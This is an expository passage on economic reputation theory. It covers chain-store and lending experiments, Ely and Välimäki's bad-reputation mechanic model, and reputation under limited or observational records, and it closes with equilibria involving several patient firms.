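The doubt makes deterrence possible in the finite game and, if the store is patient, hard to avoid in the infinite game, where it was already possible. With a prior of 10 per cent and b = 1, at most three rivals ever enter against a store that always fights. If a is 2 and δ is 0.99, the store therefore earns at least 1.91 in every equilibrium, by the same reasoning as for the product-choice game. The doubt cannot raise the store's payoff above the complete-information range, because no outcome gives the store more than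 a.

Li and Pei study a variant in which the store chooses its prices at the same time as the rival decides whether to enter, so low prices cost the store money even if the rival stays out. Suppose that when the rival stays out, the store earns 1 with normal prices and 0.5 with low prices, and that it earns 0 if it accommodates an entrant. Rivals stay out if they expect low prices with probability at least 1/2. The top of the complete-information range is then 0.5, although a store that could commit to low prices slightly more than half the time would earn almost 0.75.

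If rivals think the store may be a type that always sets low prices, the limits on behaviour are the same as in the product-choice game. A very patient store sets low prices at least a third of the time. A subsidy of 0.25 for each entrant raises this minimum to 60 per cent, and the minimum approaches 100 per cent as the subsidy approaches 0.5. Above 0.5, rivals enter even if they are certain to meet low prices, and the store stops setting them.

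### Lenders and borrowers in the laboratory

The finite models predict precisely when a patient player's good behaviour should end. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested these predictions using a lending game with the same structure as the entry game. One borrower met eight lenders in turn. If a lender made a loan, the borrower then repaid or defaulted. Later lenders could see what had happened.

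Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the sessions in which a third of borrowers were assigned payoffs that made them prefer to repay. An ordinary borrower got 150 for defaulting, 60 for repaying and 10 if he received no loan. A lender got 40 from a repaid loan, lost 100 on a default and got 10 if he didn't lend. He should therefore lend only if he thinks the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or about 79 per cent.

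With these numbers, an ordinary borrower should always repay the first three loans and start to default at random in the fourth period. After many repetitions of the eight-period game, people played roughly this way, but they repaid more often and for longer than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt showed that this behaviour would be rational if lenders arrived at the laboratory believing that 17 per cent of ordinary borrowers would act as if they preferred to repay. They called this belief a "homemade prior". In these sessions, it would delay the first defaults from the fourth period to the fifth.

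An explanation with a free parameter can fit almost any result, so it matters whether the parameter's estimated value stays the same when the experiment changes. Camerer and Weigelt estimated it at about 17 per cent when a third of borrowers had the honest payoffs, when a tenth did, and in later sessions when none did.

Schmidt was more cautious, because each estimate used only the first period with substantial defaulting. He re-estimated the model from all the moves, allowing some to be random. For the sessions without honest borrowers, the standard model fitted so badly that the best estimate treated every move as a coin toss. With a homemade prior, the estimated share of random moves fell from 48 per cent in the first third of the sessions to 19 per cent in the last third. The homemade prior thus improved the fit a great deal, and people seemed to learn. But Schmidt found no consistent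 size across experiments for the homemade prior or for the other adjustments he tried.

He also describes an experiment by Neral and Ochs that tested a stranger prediction. They reduced what an ordinary borrower gained by defaulting. In the model's randomising phase, this should make lenders lend less often without changing the borrower's behaviour, although one would intuitively expect him to default less and lenders to trust him more. Lenders in that phase lend just often enough to keep him indifferent between repaying and defaulting. With the payoffs above, they should lend 64 per cent of the time after a repayment, but only 44 per cent if defaulting gave the borrower 100 instead of 150.

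Neral and Ochs found that both predictions failed, and a homemade prior could not explain why. But each borrower faced the same lender for all six periods, so the experiment was not a clean test of play against one-time opponents.

### Entrants in the laboratory

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play the chain-store game with one store and eight different entrants. In some sessions, some stores had payoffs that made fighting their best choice. In other sessions no store did, so theory predicts that every entrant enters and the store never fights, if everyone believes what they are told. Stores without such payoffs often fought the early entrants in both kinds of session. The backward reasoning behind Selten's paradox therefore predicted people's behavior poorly, but several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions also fit it poorly.

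Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs to test whether stores fight more when they have more entrants to deter. They recruited people at Princeton and had them face either four or eight entrants. A third of the stores were committed, and entrants knew this proportion but not which stores were committed. An ordinary store got 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 if it accommodated and 70 if it fought. Each store stated in advance what it would do if the entrant came in. The researchers therefore recorded a choice even when the entrant stayed out, but later entrants did not see that choice.

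An ordinary store loses 90 points by fighting and gains 140 if this keeps the next entrant out. It is indifferent about fighting when the next entrant stays out 9 times in 14, so entrants should come in 36 per cent of the time in the randomising phase. With four entrants, this phase should start at once. With eight, an ordinary store should be certain to fight any of the first three that comes in, and those three should stay out.

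People behaved much the same in both versions. With four entrants, more than 80 per cent of first entrants came in. With eight, the predicted rate was zero, but the actual rate was not significantly different from the rate with four. Most ordinary stores accommodated the first entrant, and they did so significantly more often with eight entrants than with four, the opposite of the prediction.

Deterrence developed after the first two periods, when entry fell against stores that had never backed down. Stores that had backed down attracted significantly more entrants. But many ordinary stores kept fighting until the second-to-last entrant, when, according to the model, they had too little left to protect.

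When Tingley and Walter had other people play the game just once, ordinary stores chose to fight only 8 per cent of the time, so a simple taste for fighting doesn't explain these results. Differences between people explain more. Some of those who played ordinary stores nearly always fought, and others accommodated every time. One of them advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time".

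Such people change what entrants can learn from a fight. In the model with eight entrants, every store fights the first one, so later entrants learn nothing from that fight. In the experiment, even after practice, ordinary stores accommodated the first entrant about half the time. Later entrants who saw a fight should then have raised their probability that the store was committed from 1/3 to 1/2. It was therefore reasonable for early entrants to risk entering and for later ones to be more careful.

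### One opponent or many

The original theorem distinguishes opponents who return from opponents who play once. In the 1982 models, this distinction should not affect how a player builds a reputation. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* tested this with chain-store and buyer-seller games, and found that people challenged a reputation builder significantly more often when they would meet him repeatedly.

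Its explanation is that reputation builders don't randomise as the equilibrium requires, which makes them more predictable, so testing one early yields useful information. An entrant who will return can use that information himself, whereas a one-time entrant bears the whole risk of a fight and leaves most of the information to others. On this evidence, short-run opponents are easier to deter than the finite models imply.

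Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, also had a long-run player face short-run opponents, and varied whether the opponents could see her past choices. Letting them see those choices seldom hurt her, but it helped her less than theory suggests. When concern for her reputation conflicted with concern for other people's payoffs, concern for others was stronger.

Beck examined whether stores deter entry better when they can react faster. The same incumbent faced new entrants in five rounds. An entrant had to invest for a total of 60 seconds during the first three minutes of a round, and the incumbent could pay to make this more expensive. An entrant who invested throughout earned 180 if the incumbent never interfered and lost 60 if it always did.

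In one version, both sides could change their actions at any moment, while in the other they chose simultaneously once a minute. Incumbents built significantly stronger reputations when they could react at any moment, and had them from the first round rather than after about three. Beck attributes this to the larger number of clear signals an incumbent can send. An entrant who can still withdraw also has his own reason to respond to a fight, whereas in Selten's game only later entrants can respond.

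### Experiments without a last period

Most of these experiments test finite games, and many assign some players the payoffs of a commitment type. They show that people build reputations, often successfully, even when the experimenters have created no commitment types. They cannot show whether a patient player's payoff stays within the range of the 1990 theorem, because the entry game with a known last period and complete information has a single predicted payoff of 0 instead of a range.

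Li and Pei wrote in 2021 that they knew of no experiments on repeated games between a patient player of uncertain type and a sequence of myopic opponents. They must have meant games without a known end, since Camerer and Weigelt had tested a finite game of this kind in 1988.

A laboratory experiment can create such a game by letting chance decide after each period whether to continue, as Tingley and Walter suggest for future work. With their payoffs and no committed stores, the complete-information range would run from 160 to 300 points per period, and a store could deter everyone if the chance of continuing was at least 39 per cent. With a chance of 7/8, the store would face eight entrants on average, as in their longer game, but entry in every period and complete deterrence would both be equilibria.

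## Customers who see only part of what happened

The reputation floor depends on later customers seeing what the patient player did, at least through noise. In the product-choice game they always can, because every customer buys something and the firm's effort shows even when nobody trusts it. But if nobody eats at a restaurant, nobody finds out how good its food would have been, so a small chance that the cook is conscientious may make no difference.

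### A seller whom nobody tries

Suppose each customer first decides whether to buy. If he does, the seller supplies a good item or a bad one, and all later customers see which. A good item gives both sides a payoff of 1, while a bad one gives the seller 2 and the customer −1. If he doesn't buy, both get 0 and later customers have no item to observe.

A patient seller can earn anything from 0 to 1 if customers know her payoffs. A grim-trigger strategy gives her 1 when δ is at least 1/2. She can't earn more, because a customer buys only if he expects a good item with probability at least 1/2. She must therefore be willing to supply one. She earns 0 if nobody ever buys.

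Now suppose customers believe there is a 1 per cent chance that she is an honest type who always supplies good items. "Nobody buys" is still an equilibrium. A customer who expects a normal seller to supply a bad item would get 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98 on average by buying, so he stays away. The next customer learns nothing from this, so he holds the same belief and stays away too.

Customers can be right to stay away even from a patient seller who could prove her honesty by supplying a good item if somebody bought by mistake. That would bring her 1 in every later period, and customers would buy if they expected her to do it. But suppose that after a bad item everyone moves to the complete-information equilibrium worth 1. A bad item is then worth 2(1 − δ) + δ to her, which is more than the 1 she gets by supplying good items from then on, so a normal seller would supply a bad one. It is odd that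 a bad item should win customers' trust, but the definition of equilibrium does not exclude it, and their response is never observed because nobody buys.

Fudenberg and Levine dealt with this problem in the 1989 article that introduced the floor. Two strategies are observationally equivalent if they lead to the same observations, given what the opponent does. When the customer stays away, "always good" and "always bad" are equivalent, so he can believe either for as long as he likes. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, states the corrected floor for a type that always plays α as

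min over β in B(α) of u₁(α, β).

Here B(α) is the set of replies β that are not weakly dominated and are best responses to some α′ that a customer playing β could not tell apart from α. With noise, the formula also allows an α′ that looks almost the same as α. In this game, staying away is a best response to bad items, and a customer who stays away cannot tell good items from bad ones. The floor is therefore 0, and the whole range from 0 to 1 remains possible.

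The chain store avoids this problem, even though its rivals also move first. A rival who stays out never learns how the store would have responded, but the store wants him to stay out. If he enters, everyone will see the response.

The seller would also escape it if a few customers, say one in 20, had to buy from her whatever they thought. By the doubling argument, she needs at most six sales to these customers before everybody buys, and six sales take 120 periods on average. If she always supplies good items and δ is 0.999, she gets at least about 0.89.

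High payoffs are also possible here when customers fear a type that always supplies *bad* items. A normal seller can prove that she isn't that type by supplying a good item to the first customer, and earn 1 from then on. This works because customers can tell a good item from a bad one once they have seen it.

### The honest mechanic

Drivers can rarely judge whether their car needed the repair they paid for. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a mechanic whose concern for her reputation destroys all the gains from trade. Each period a new driver decides whether to hire her. His car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only she can tell which. The right repair gives him u and the wrong one −w, where w > u > 0. If he doesn't hire her, both get 0. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as her customer. Later drivers see which repair she made but not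 which one the car needed.

If u is 1 and w is 2, a driver hires her only if he expects the right repair with probability at least 2/3. If she gave every car the same repair, he would lose 1/2 on average.

Suppose first that drivers know her to be honest. In one equilibrium, she makes the right repair every time, everyone hires her, and both sides get 1. This is an equilibrium for every δ because nobody can gain by doing otherwise. If she is patient, lower payoffs are possible too. Suppose nobody hires her, and if somebody did, a tune-up would win her everyone's trust and a new engine would lose her all customers for good. When δ is at least 3/4, she would give every car a tune-up, so drivers are right to stay away. Her equilibrium payoffs under complete information therefore range from 0 to 1.

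Now suppose drivers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. An honest mechanic who always makes the right repair replaces half of them, so each new engine doubles the odds that she is a crook. After seven in a row, drivers think this 56 per cent likely, and an eighth would raise that to 72 per cent. They never hire a mechanic they think is more than two-thirds likely to be a crook, because even perfect repairs by an honest one wouldn't make up for the risk.

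Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 10*) and Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008, *When is Reputation Bad?*) explain how honest business then breaks down. Suppose the mechanic has just replaced seven engines, the next car really needs a new one, and δ is 0.9. If she replaces the engine, she gets 1 today and never sees another customer, for an average of 0.1. If she does a useless tune-up instead, she gets −2 today but proves that she isn't a crook. If drivers then trust her, she gets 1 in every later period, for an average of 0.7, so she does the tune-up.

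The driver who arrives after seven engine replacements can work this out. Whatever his car needed, an honest mechanic would give him a tune-up and a crook would give him a new engine. He expects to lose 1/2 in both cases, so he stays away.

Seven new engines are now enough to end her business, so she faces the same temptation after six. The driver who comes after six therefore stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier driver, back to the first, so nobody ever hires her. She earns 0 instead of 1, although drivers are 99 per cent sure that she wants exactly what they want. If they were even surer, the argument would only need more steps.

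She could try to stop the unravelling by randomising at the critical moment, but this fails too. A driver hires her only if she would fit a needed engine with probability at least 1/3 and would avoid a needless one with the same probability. An honest mechanic then fits an engine in at most five-sixths of all cases, so each engine still raises the odds that she is a crook by at least a fifth. Consider the highest belief at which anyone hires her. Just below it, one more engine would take the belief over the top and end her business. She would then strictly prefer the tune-up, so nobody would hire her there after all. Wolitzky gives the required patience as

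δ > (u + w)/(2u + w),

which is 3/4 here.

This version of the argument assumes that drivers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. If they trusted her only partly after a suspicious tune-up, she would have less reason to do one. Ely and Välimäki showed that even then, the honest mechanic's highest equilibrium payoff tends to 0 as δ approaches 1.

In the example, the mechanic must be willing to fit a needed engine whenever somebody hires her. Doing a tune-up instead would lower her payoff today by 3, so her future after a tune-up, discounted to today, can be worth at most 3(1 − δ) more than her future after an engine. Her payoff is therefore at most 2.5(1 − δ) higher than it would be after one more engine. The 2.5 is 1 for today's repair plus 1.5 for the even chance that the car needs a tune-up. It takes at most 30 engines to raise the belief from 1 per cent past two-thirds, so she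 can't average more than 75(1 − δ) in any equilibrium, which is 0.075 at δ = 0.999 and 0.0075 at δ = 0.9999.

In the product-choice game, a normal firm distinguishes itself from a bad one by working harder, which customers like, but the mechanic can do so only by making the wrong repair, which hurts them. Wolitzky mentions a 2001 forerunner in which Stephen Morris studied an adviser who may secretly favour one option. If she cares much more about being trusted tomorrow than about today's decision, her advice today carries no information, because both kinds of adviser would make any recommendation that improved her reputation.

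### When reputation is bad

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine looked for the features of the mechanic's game that produce this result. They proved that a patient player's highest equilibrium payoff falls to what she gets when nobody deals with her if the game meets the following conditions:

- Short-run players can stay away, and nobody then sees what the patient player would have done.
- She can do no worse in equilibrium than when they stay away.
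- They deal with her only if they expect certain "friendly" actions, such as honest repairs, with enough probability.
- Every friendly action that an equilibrium could sustain sometimes produces a bad signal, such as a new engine, which is likelier still from a bad type. She can make bad signals rarer by switching to another action, which they call a temptation.
- Bad types are likely enough compared with types committed to friendly actions.

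Doctors, stockbrokers and the International Monetary Fund may be in the mechanic's position, since clients can decline their advice and may read a drastic recommendation as a sign of bad motives. Letting later clients learn how earlier cases turned out doesn't help unless this information is perfectly accurate. The fourth condition always fails when people see exactly what the patient player did, as in the example of the seller of good and bad items.

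The last condition is weaker than it looks. If drivers put a probability above 1/3 on the mechanic being committed to honest repairs, they hire her whatever they believe about the other types, and there is an equilibrium in which a patient normal mechanic earns close to 1. But the bad result returns once committed honest mechanics and crooks are both rare enough, even if the honest type is a thousand times as common. As long as the normal mechanic repairs honestly, she fits new engines just as often as the committed one. A run of new engines therefore makes a crook likelier without making the committed type any likelier relative to the normal one. Ely and colleagues conclude that bad reputation follows from almost every sufficiently small doubt about the mechanic.

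They also describe a solution in which she can publicly give a driver enough money to make hiring her worthwhile even if she repairs every car the same way. A crook never gives money away, so one gift to the first driver proves her honest and costs a patient mechanic very little. Ely and Välimäki found that returning customers also solve the problem, because a driver who cares about future visits has reason to keep testing her.

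Forgetful customers can also save the market. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines the mechanic's game with drivers who see only recent periods. With the numbers above, drivers who see only the last seven repairs never become more than 56 per cent sure that she is a crook. They always hire her, so she has no reason to make a wrong repair and earns 1. Their information is useless to them because it never changes what they do. If they remember enough for it to matter, she is again tempted to make wrong repairs. Drivers who see a run of engine replacements stay away, which leaves later drivers with no new evidence, so they stay away too. Limiting memory in this way never lets drivers learn something valuable while keeping the mechanic honest.

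### Acting at the right moment

The mechanic's private diagnosis is not enough by itself to ruin her. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) studied players who want a reputation for doing something in the right circumstances, when only they can see them. Outsiders learn how often such a player takes each action (the marginal distribution), but not in which circumstances.

One of their examples is deterrence. Each period a new opponent decides whether to attack. The long-run player then either hears an alarm or doesn't, and the signal is right with probability 0.9. She decides whether to fight back. Later opponents see whether she fought but not whether she had heard an alarm. Let the payoffs be as follows, with x still to be chosen:

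| Long-run player | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Holds fire | 1 | 0.3 |
| Fights | x | 0 |

If she holds fire, an opponent gets 1 for keeping the peace and 2 for attacking. If she fights, he gets −1 for keeping the peace and 0 for attacking. He therefore gains 1 by attacking unless his choice affects hers. If she fought after every alarm and at no other time, he would get 0.8 from peace and 0.2 from attacking. This is the pure strategy she would most like to commit to, and it would earn her 0.9.

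The older reputation bounds are useless here. If her opponents attack and she follows this strategy, she fights 90 per cent of the time. They could explain that by supposing she fights at random with that frequency, in which case they should keep attacking. The corrected floor is then 0.1, less than the 0.37 she gets from never fighting.

Luo and Wolitzky ask whether a normal player would ever fight at random. Suppose x is 0.3, so that fighting lowers her payoff by 0.3 after an alarm and by 0.7 without one. When nobody attacks, alarms ring in 10 per cent of periods. Fighting after every alarm then lowers her payoff by 0.03 a period on average, while fighting just as often but at random lowers it by 0.066. Later opponents can't tell the two apart, so her future payoffs are the same either way and she would never choose to fight at random. Once opponents learn that she fights as often as the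 committed type would, they must conclude that she also fights at the same times, and they stop attacking.

If x is 0.9, fighting without an alarm lowers the player's payoff by only 0.1, so a normal player who wants to fight a certain share of the time prefers to do it when no alarm has rung. Opponents know this, and fighting without an alarm encourages attacks.

Under complete information, she can deter opponents only if she is willing to fight after an alarm. When x is 0.3, her opponents can make her willing only by lowering her future payoff by 0.3 each time she holds fire. She holds fire in nine periods out of ten, so she gets at most 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. When x is 0.9, the same penalty would make her fight even without an alarm, and nothing she can be made willing to do deters an attack.

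| | x = 0.3 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of a patient player under complete information | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.37 only |
| With a small chance that she is committed to fighting only after alarms | At least about 0.9 | About 0.37 |

The two entries in the last row hold in different limits. The first requires enough patience for a given probability of the committed type, and the second requires that probability to be small enough for a given δ.

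The general theorem has two conditions besides a positive probability of the type she imitates. First, she must strictly lose by rearranging her actions among her private signals while keeping the frequency of each action the same. Luo and Wolitzky call such a strategy confound-defeating. This is often easy to check. If signals and actions each have a natural order and a higher signal always makes a higher action relatively more attractive, every strategy that matches higher signals with higher actions is confound-defeating. Second, no other commitment type can produce the same frequencies. If opponents also thought she might be a type that fights at random 90 per cent of the time, the result could fail, unless they thought that type much less likely than the one that fights only after alarms.

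Their second example is a seafood chef who sees how good the day's catch is. Guests want good fish cooked carefully, and later guests learn how carefully she cooked but not how good the fish was. If taking care is harder for her on bad days, she can secure 1.5, the payoff from being known to take care on good days. If it is harder on good days, a small doubt leaves her with about 0, as under complete information.

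Honest repairs also pass the test, because an honest mechanic always loses by swapping a right repair for a wrong one. She is ruined because drivers who stay away see no repairs. Luo and Wolitzky show that if every driver has some small chance of having to hire her anyway, perhaps after a breakdown far from any other garage, she can secure her full commitment payoff when she is patient. The result requires that drivers give any positive probability to a mechanic committed to right repairs, and that no other commitment type makes the two repairs equally often.

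Pure talk fails the test because a false statement is, in itself, no worse for the speaker than a true one. A small penalty for lying is enough to fix this. For example, a prosecutor who slightly dislikes recommending that an innocent person be convicted can build a reputation for a particular policy of recommendations, even if judges never learn who was guilty.

### Customers with short memories

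eBay has shown buyers how many positive and negative ratings a seller received in the last six months, but not their order. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, asked whether a seller can build a reputation on so little. Here is his version of the product-choice game with numbers filled in:

| | Customer trusts | Customer doesn't trust |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1, 1 | −1, 0.5 |
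| Low quality | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A customer trusts the seller if he expects high quality with probability at least 1/2. High quality costs the seller 0.5 if he trusts her and 1 if he doesn't. With complete information and full records, a patient seller can earn anything from 0 to 1.

Now suppose each customer sees only how often the seller supplied high and low quality in the last K periods. He doesn't know the order or how long she has been in business, and he doesn't see what other customers did. With some probability she is a type that always supplies high quality. Pei proved that the seller, if patient, then gets at least about 1 in every Nash equilibrium, even if K is 1.

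The doubling argument cannot explain this, because customers who see only yesterday's quality never accumulate evidence. Pei shows instead that a normal seller would never ruin a clean record and later restore it. Suppose K = 1. The seller must supply high quality today whether she is restoring her record or keeping it clean, and tomorrow's customer sees the same thing in both cases. Today's customer, however, has just seen low quality if she is restoring her record and high quality if she is keeping it clean. She would restore her record only if customers trusted clean records more, and in that case keeping it clean costs her less than restoring it. A seller willing to restore her record therefore strictly prefers never to ruin it.

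So in her career, a normal seller supplies low quality at most once while her record is clean. In Pei's model δ is the probability that the game continues, so at δ = 0.999 a career lasts 1,000 periods on average. The committed type has a clean record in nearly all of them. If the prior probability of that type is 1 per cent, a customer who sees that quality was high yesterday should think low quality today at most 9 per cent likely, so he trusts her. A seller who always supplies high quality loses at most her first customer, and her payoff is at least 0.998.

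Pei's theorem covers all games in which the players' actions have a natural order, the patient player's payoff rises with her opponent's action and falls with her own, and each player finds a higher action more attractive when the other's is higher. The theorem also requires the committed type to play the highest action.

A longer memory can be worse for customers. Pei found that they are sure to get nearly the best possible outcome only if K is below some cutoff. Suppose K is 3 and the normal seller supplies low quality in every third period. Customers always see two high and one low, so they know she is normal. But no customer knows whether he will get low quality himself, and a one-in-three risk doesn't deter him. She averages about 1.17, which is more than she could earn under complete information with full records. Like the warranty seller's hidden coin, her schedule lets customers check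 how often she supplies low quality but not predict when. With K = 1 she can't do this, because a customer who sees low quality can distrust her without wondering whether it was an isolated lapse.

The result depends on high quality being cheaper to supply to customers who trust the seller. In other markets, a seller gains more by cheating customers who trust her than by cheating those who don't. Wolitzky describes a model of such a market by Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in which customers see the exact sequence of the seller's recent actions. Trust grows gradually with the time since she last exploited anyone. Once her visible record is clean, she exploits the next customer and the cycle starts again. In the model's stationary equilibria, a patient seller can still secure her commitment payoff, but only if customers' memories are long enough.

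### Customers who watch one another

*Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) assumes that each customer sees the seller's last K actions and the choices of all earlier customers. In a village market, for example, people may remember who shopped where for longer than they remember what the goods were like. Pei found that seeing earlier customers' choices can make reputation fail. However large K is and however patient the seller, there are equilibria in which she gets no more than in her worst static equilibrium, despite a small chance that she is committed to high quality.

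In the game above, with K = 1, the failure can work like this. Until somebody trusts the seller, a customer who sees low quality yesterday doesn't trust her, and one who sees high quality trusts her with probability

(1 − δ)/δ.

Once one customer trusts her, all later customers can see it, and the market moves to a phase in which she supplies high quality and everyone trusts her. Supplying high quality while distrusted lowers her payoff by 1 today, but gives her a chance of (1 − δ)/δ of entering a phase worth 1 to her tomorrow. Discounted to today, that chance exactly offsets the loss, so she is indifferent, and her payoff is 0.

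A seller who always supplies high quality will eventually win her first customer, but it takes 99 periods on average at δ = 0.99 and 999 at δ = 0.999. The wait is longer for a more patient seller because she will work for a smaller chance of trust. Customers then respond less to what they see, so later customers learn less about the seller from their choices. Each customer directly sees only the previous period's quality, so he cannot tell a seller who has supplied high quality for many periods from one who did so only in the last.

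Pei proved that customers never settle permanently on distrust, and that in games like this one a seller who keeps quality high eventually gets at least K/(K + 1) of her commitment payoff per period, or one half when K = 1. But these higher payoffs come so late that they add little to her discounted average.

The two papers seem to disagree about the same game, with the same committed type and the same short record. Their results differ because of what customers know about one another, not how much they remember about quality, since either result can occur with K = 1. If customers see only the seller's record, all those who see a clean one are in the same position, and how the market treats her tomorrow depends only on what she does today. She then strictly prefers keeping a clean record to restoring it, which is why customers can trust it.

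If customers also see earlier customers' choices, how they treat the seller tomorrow can depend on whether today's customer trusted her. In the equilibrium above, a seller who supplies low quality to the first customer who trusts her must be punished only lightly. At δ = 0.9, her continuation payoff is then about 0.94, compared with 1 if she had supplied high quality. This leniency cancels the saving from serving a trusting customer, so a normal seller with a clean record is again willing to supply low quality. A clean record no longer guarantees much about today's quality, and customers can go on distrusting her because their predecessors did. An equilibrium of this kind can exist even if each customer sees only one predecessor's choice and the exact sequence of the last K actions.

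Pei suggests that this may help explain why distrust persists in some markets in developing countries, such as those for malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder. He also finds that longer records don't help if they are still finite. Inspecting a small share of the goods on sale can help, provided the inspectors certify the good ones and nobody can forge the certificate. A customer who sees a certificate buys even if he distrusted the seller before, and later customers learn something about her quality from his purchase.

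Publicly exposing the bad items that inspectors find would not work. If they check 5 per cent of goods, a good item is only slightly more likely than a bad one to carry no warning, so the lack of a warning won't persuade a customer with serious doubts. Pei shows that when there are two possible actions, the seller can secure her commitment payoff in every equilibrium if and only if customers sometimes receive a signal that only the committed type's action could have produced.

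### Records that the seller controls

Sellers, as well as the market, can create gaps in what customers know. Some pay customers to delete bad reviews, and others threaten to sue. Recent theory covers such erasure and censorship, and also a subtler method, in which the patient player prevents some evidence from arising.

Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, study a technical adviser who works with one short-lived engineer after another. At each opportunity, she can release a project with a warning that it may need unusually intensive work, or withhold it. If she releases it, the engineer chooses between the standard method, which fails exactly when the warning was right, and an expensive intensive method, which always succeeds. The outcome therefore shows whether her warning was right if the engineer uses the standard method, but usually reveals nothing about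 her judgement if the engineer uses the intensive one.

Nobody, including the adviser, knows how good her judgement is. She values the current project and her reputation, but each further gain in reputation is worth less to her than the one before, so she dislikes tests. If others believe her judgement is good with probability p, her reputation is worth 2p − p² to her. At p = 0.5 this is 0.75. A test that would move p to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability would lower the average to 0.71.

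Engineers can learn the standard method easily only by watching a predecessor use it. In the equilibrium that Lashkery and Lukyanov construct, the adviser first releases a project and lets an engineer test her warning. If the warning proves right and her reputation rises, she withholds the next project. The engineer after that has had nobody to watch, so he finds the standard method too hard to learn and chooses the intensive one. The adviser then goes back to releasing projects, with little risk of another revealing test. She would have no reason to withhold a project if engineers could still learn the standard method easily afterward.

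If everyone already knew how good her judgement was, she would release every project, because each is worth something to her and she would have no reputation to protect by withholding it. So the project is lost only because others doubt her, just as the mechanic loses business only because of customers' doubts. An adviser with poor judgement doesn't stay protected forever, since occasional outside reviews still provide some evidence and engineers eventually return to the standard method, but this can take a long time. Lashkery and Lukyanov prove that such an equilibrium exists for one numerical example and for others close to it, and they don't rule out equilibria without the pause.

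## More than one patient player

The range from v-low to v-high applies when only one player is patient. Many markets have several long-lived firms competing for the same one-time customers, and some have repeat customers. Good behaviour can be easier to enforce when a rival is also patient, and patient customers can be harder to persuade.

### Two shops that share their customers

Suppose two shops, A and B, both depend on warranty sales, and one new customer arrives each day. He buys from one of them, with or without a warranty, or from neither. The shop he chooses gets the payoffs in the earlier table, and a shop that sells nothing gets 0. Everybody sees where he bought and what he got. As before, a warranty sale is worth 4 to the shop if the appliance is shoddy and 2 if it is sound, or 3 on average if the shop mixes the two equally.

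In the first case, each shop tosses a coin to choose its quality, and everyone can inspect the coin afterwards. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out what any number of long-run players can earn in this case. The calculation starts with every combination of actions, pure or mixed, in which the short-run players best-respond to the long-run players and, if several act at once, to one another. Each combination gives a list of payoffs, one for each long-run player. The attainable set consists of these lists and all their weighted averages, except those that give some long-run player no more than her v-low.

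Customers can hold either shop to 0 by going to the other, so the attainable set contains every pair of positive payoffs that add up to at most 3. If this set meets the full-dimension condition of the ordinary folk theorem, every point in it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff when δ is close enough to 1.

The proof uses three phases. Suppose A is to get 2.5 a day and B 0.4.

- In the first phase, a public draw sends the customer to A with probability 5/6 and to B with probability 2/15. He buys a warranty, and the shop supplies whatever its coin tells it to.
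- If a shop's appliance doesn't match its coin, the next N customers all go to its rival.
- After that, customers divide their business in a new way for good. If A cheated, A gets 1 a day and B gets 0.3. If B cheated, A gets 1.1 and B gets 0.2.

Any later cheating starts a new punishment of N days against the cheater. The third phase determines how long N must be, because the players have least to lose there. A shop that cheats gets at most 4 immediately and then nothing for N days, while an honest shop collects its ordinary payoff for N + 1 days. When B's ordinary payoff is only 0.2, N must be at least 20 for a patient shop to prefer honesty, since 21 × 0.2 is 4.2, which is more than the 4 from cheating.

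As a reward for punishing, each shop gets 0.1 a day more in the third phase if its rival was the last to cheat. The shops hardly need this reward, because the innocent shop gets extra customers during a punishment, but punishing often hurts the punisher, as in a price war. A punisher who gave up early would become the next target and lose the 0.1 permanently. As in the ordinary folk theorem, the full-dimension condition makes such bonuses possible.

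### If customers see only the appliances

If customers can't inspect the coins, shop A can't earn 2.5, because the proof that limited a single seller to 2 also applies to A. Fudenberg and colleagues noted that the argument works for any number of long-run players, each of whom can earn at most her own v-high.

They left open whether adding patient players would lower the limit further. In their 1989 working paper, Fudenberg and Levine showed that it does not. As δ approaches 1, the equilibrium payoffs fill the part of the attainable set where no patient player earns more than their own v-high, provided that this part has full dimension. So neither of the two shops can earn more than 2, but together they can still earn 3.

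That total is remarkable, because a single shop loses a third of the potential 3 to the periods of punishment that keep it indifferent. Two shops can avoid the loss as follows. Customers buy warranties from A, which mixes equally. After a sound appliance they stay with A. After a shoddy one, a public draw moves them to B with probability 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is 2/9 when δ is 0.9. The same rules then apply to B. The shop that has the customers gets 2 and the one that is waiting gets 1:

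| Appliance that A supplies | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Shoddy | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (7/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1) = 2 | 0.9 × (7/9 × 1 + 2/9 × 2) = 1.1 |

A is indifferent, as it must be, and B averages 1. B gets the business that A loses after selling shoddy appliances, so that business is not wasted. If a public draw decides which shop has the customers on the first day, each shop expects to average 1.5. This works for any δ of at least 2/3.

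Fudenberg and Levine's proof generalises this. They give each long-run player's payoff a weight and ask how large the weighted sum can be. Suppose at least two players have non-zero weights. Whenever one of them must lose something tomorrow because of what she did today, another can gain just enough to keep the weighted sum unchanged. If her weight is twice his, a loss of 1 for her is offset by a gain of 2 for him. The gain doesn't affect his own incentives, because it depends only on her behaviour, which he can't influence. Providing incentives therefore doesn't reduce the weighted sum.

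If all the weight is on one player, gains to the others cannot offset her losses, so every loss that keeps her indifferent lowers the weighted sum. The problem is then the same as for a single long-run player, and the linear programme for one player gives the answer, which is her v-high if everybody sees the actions.

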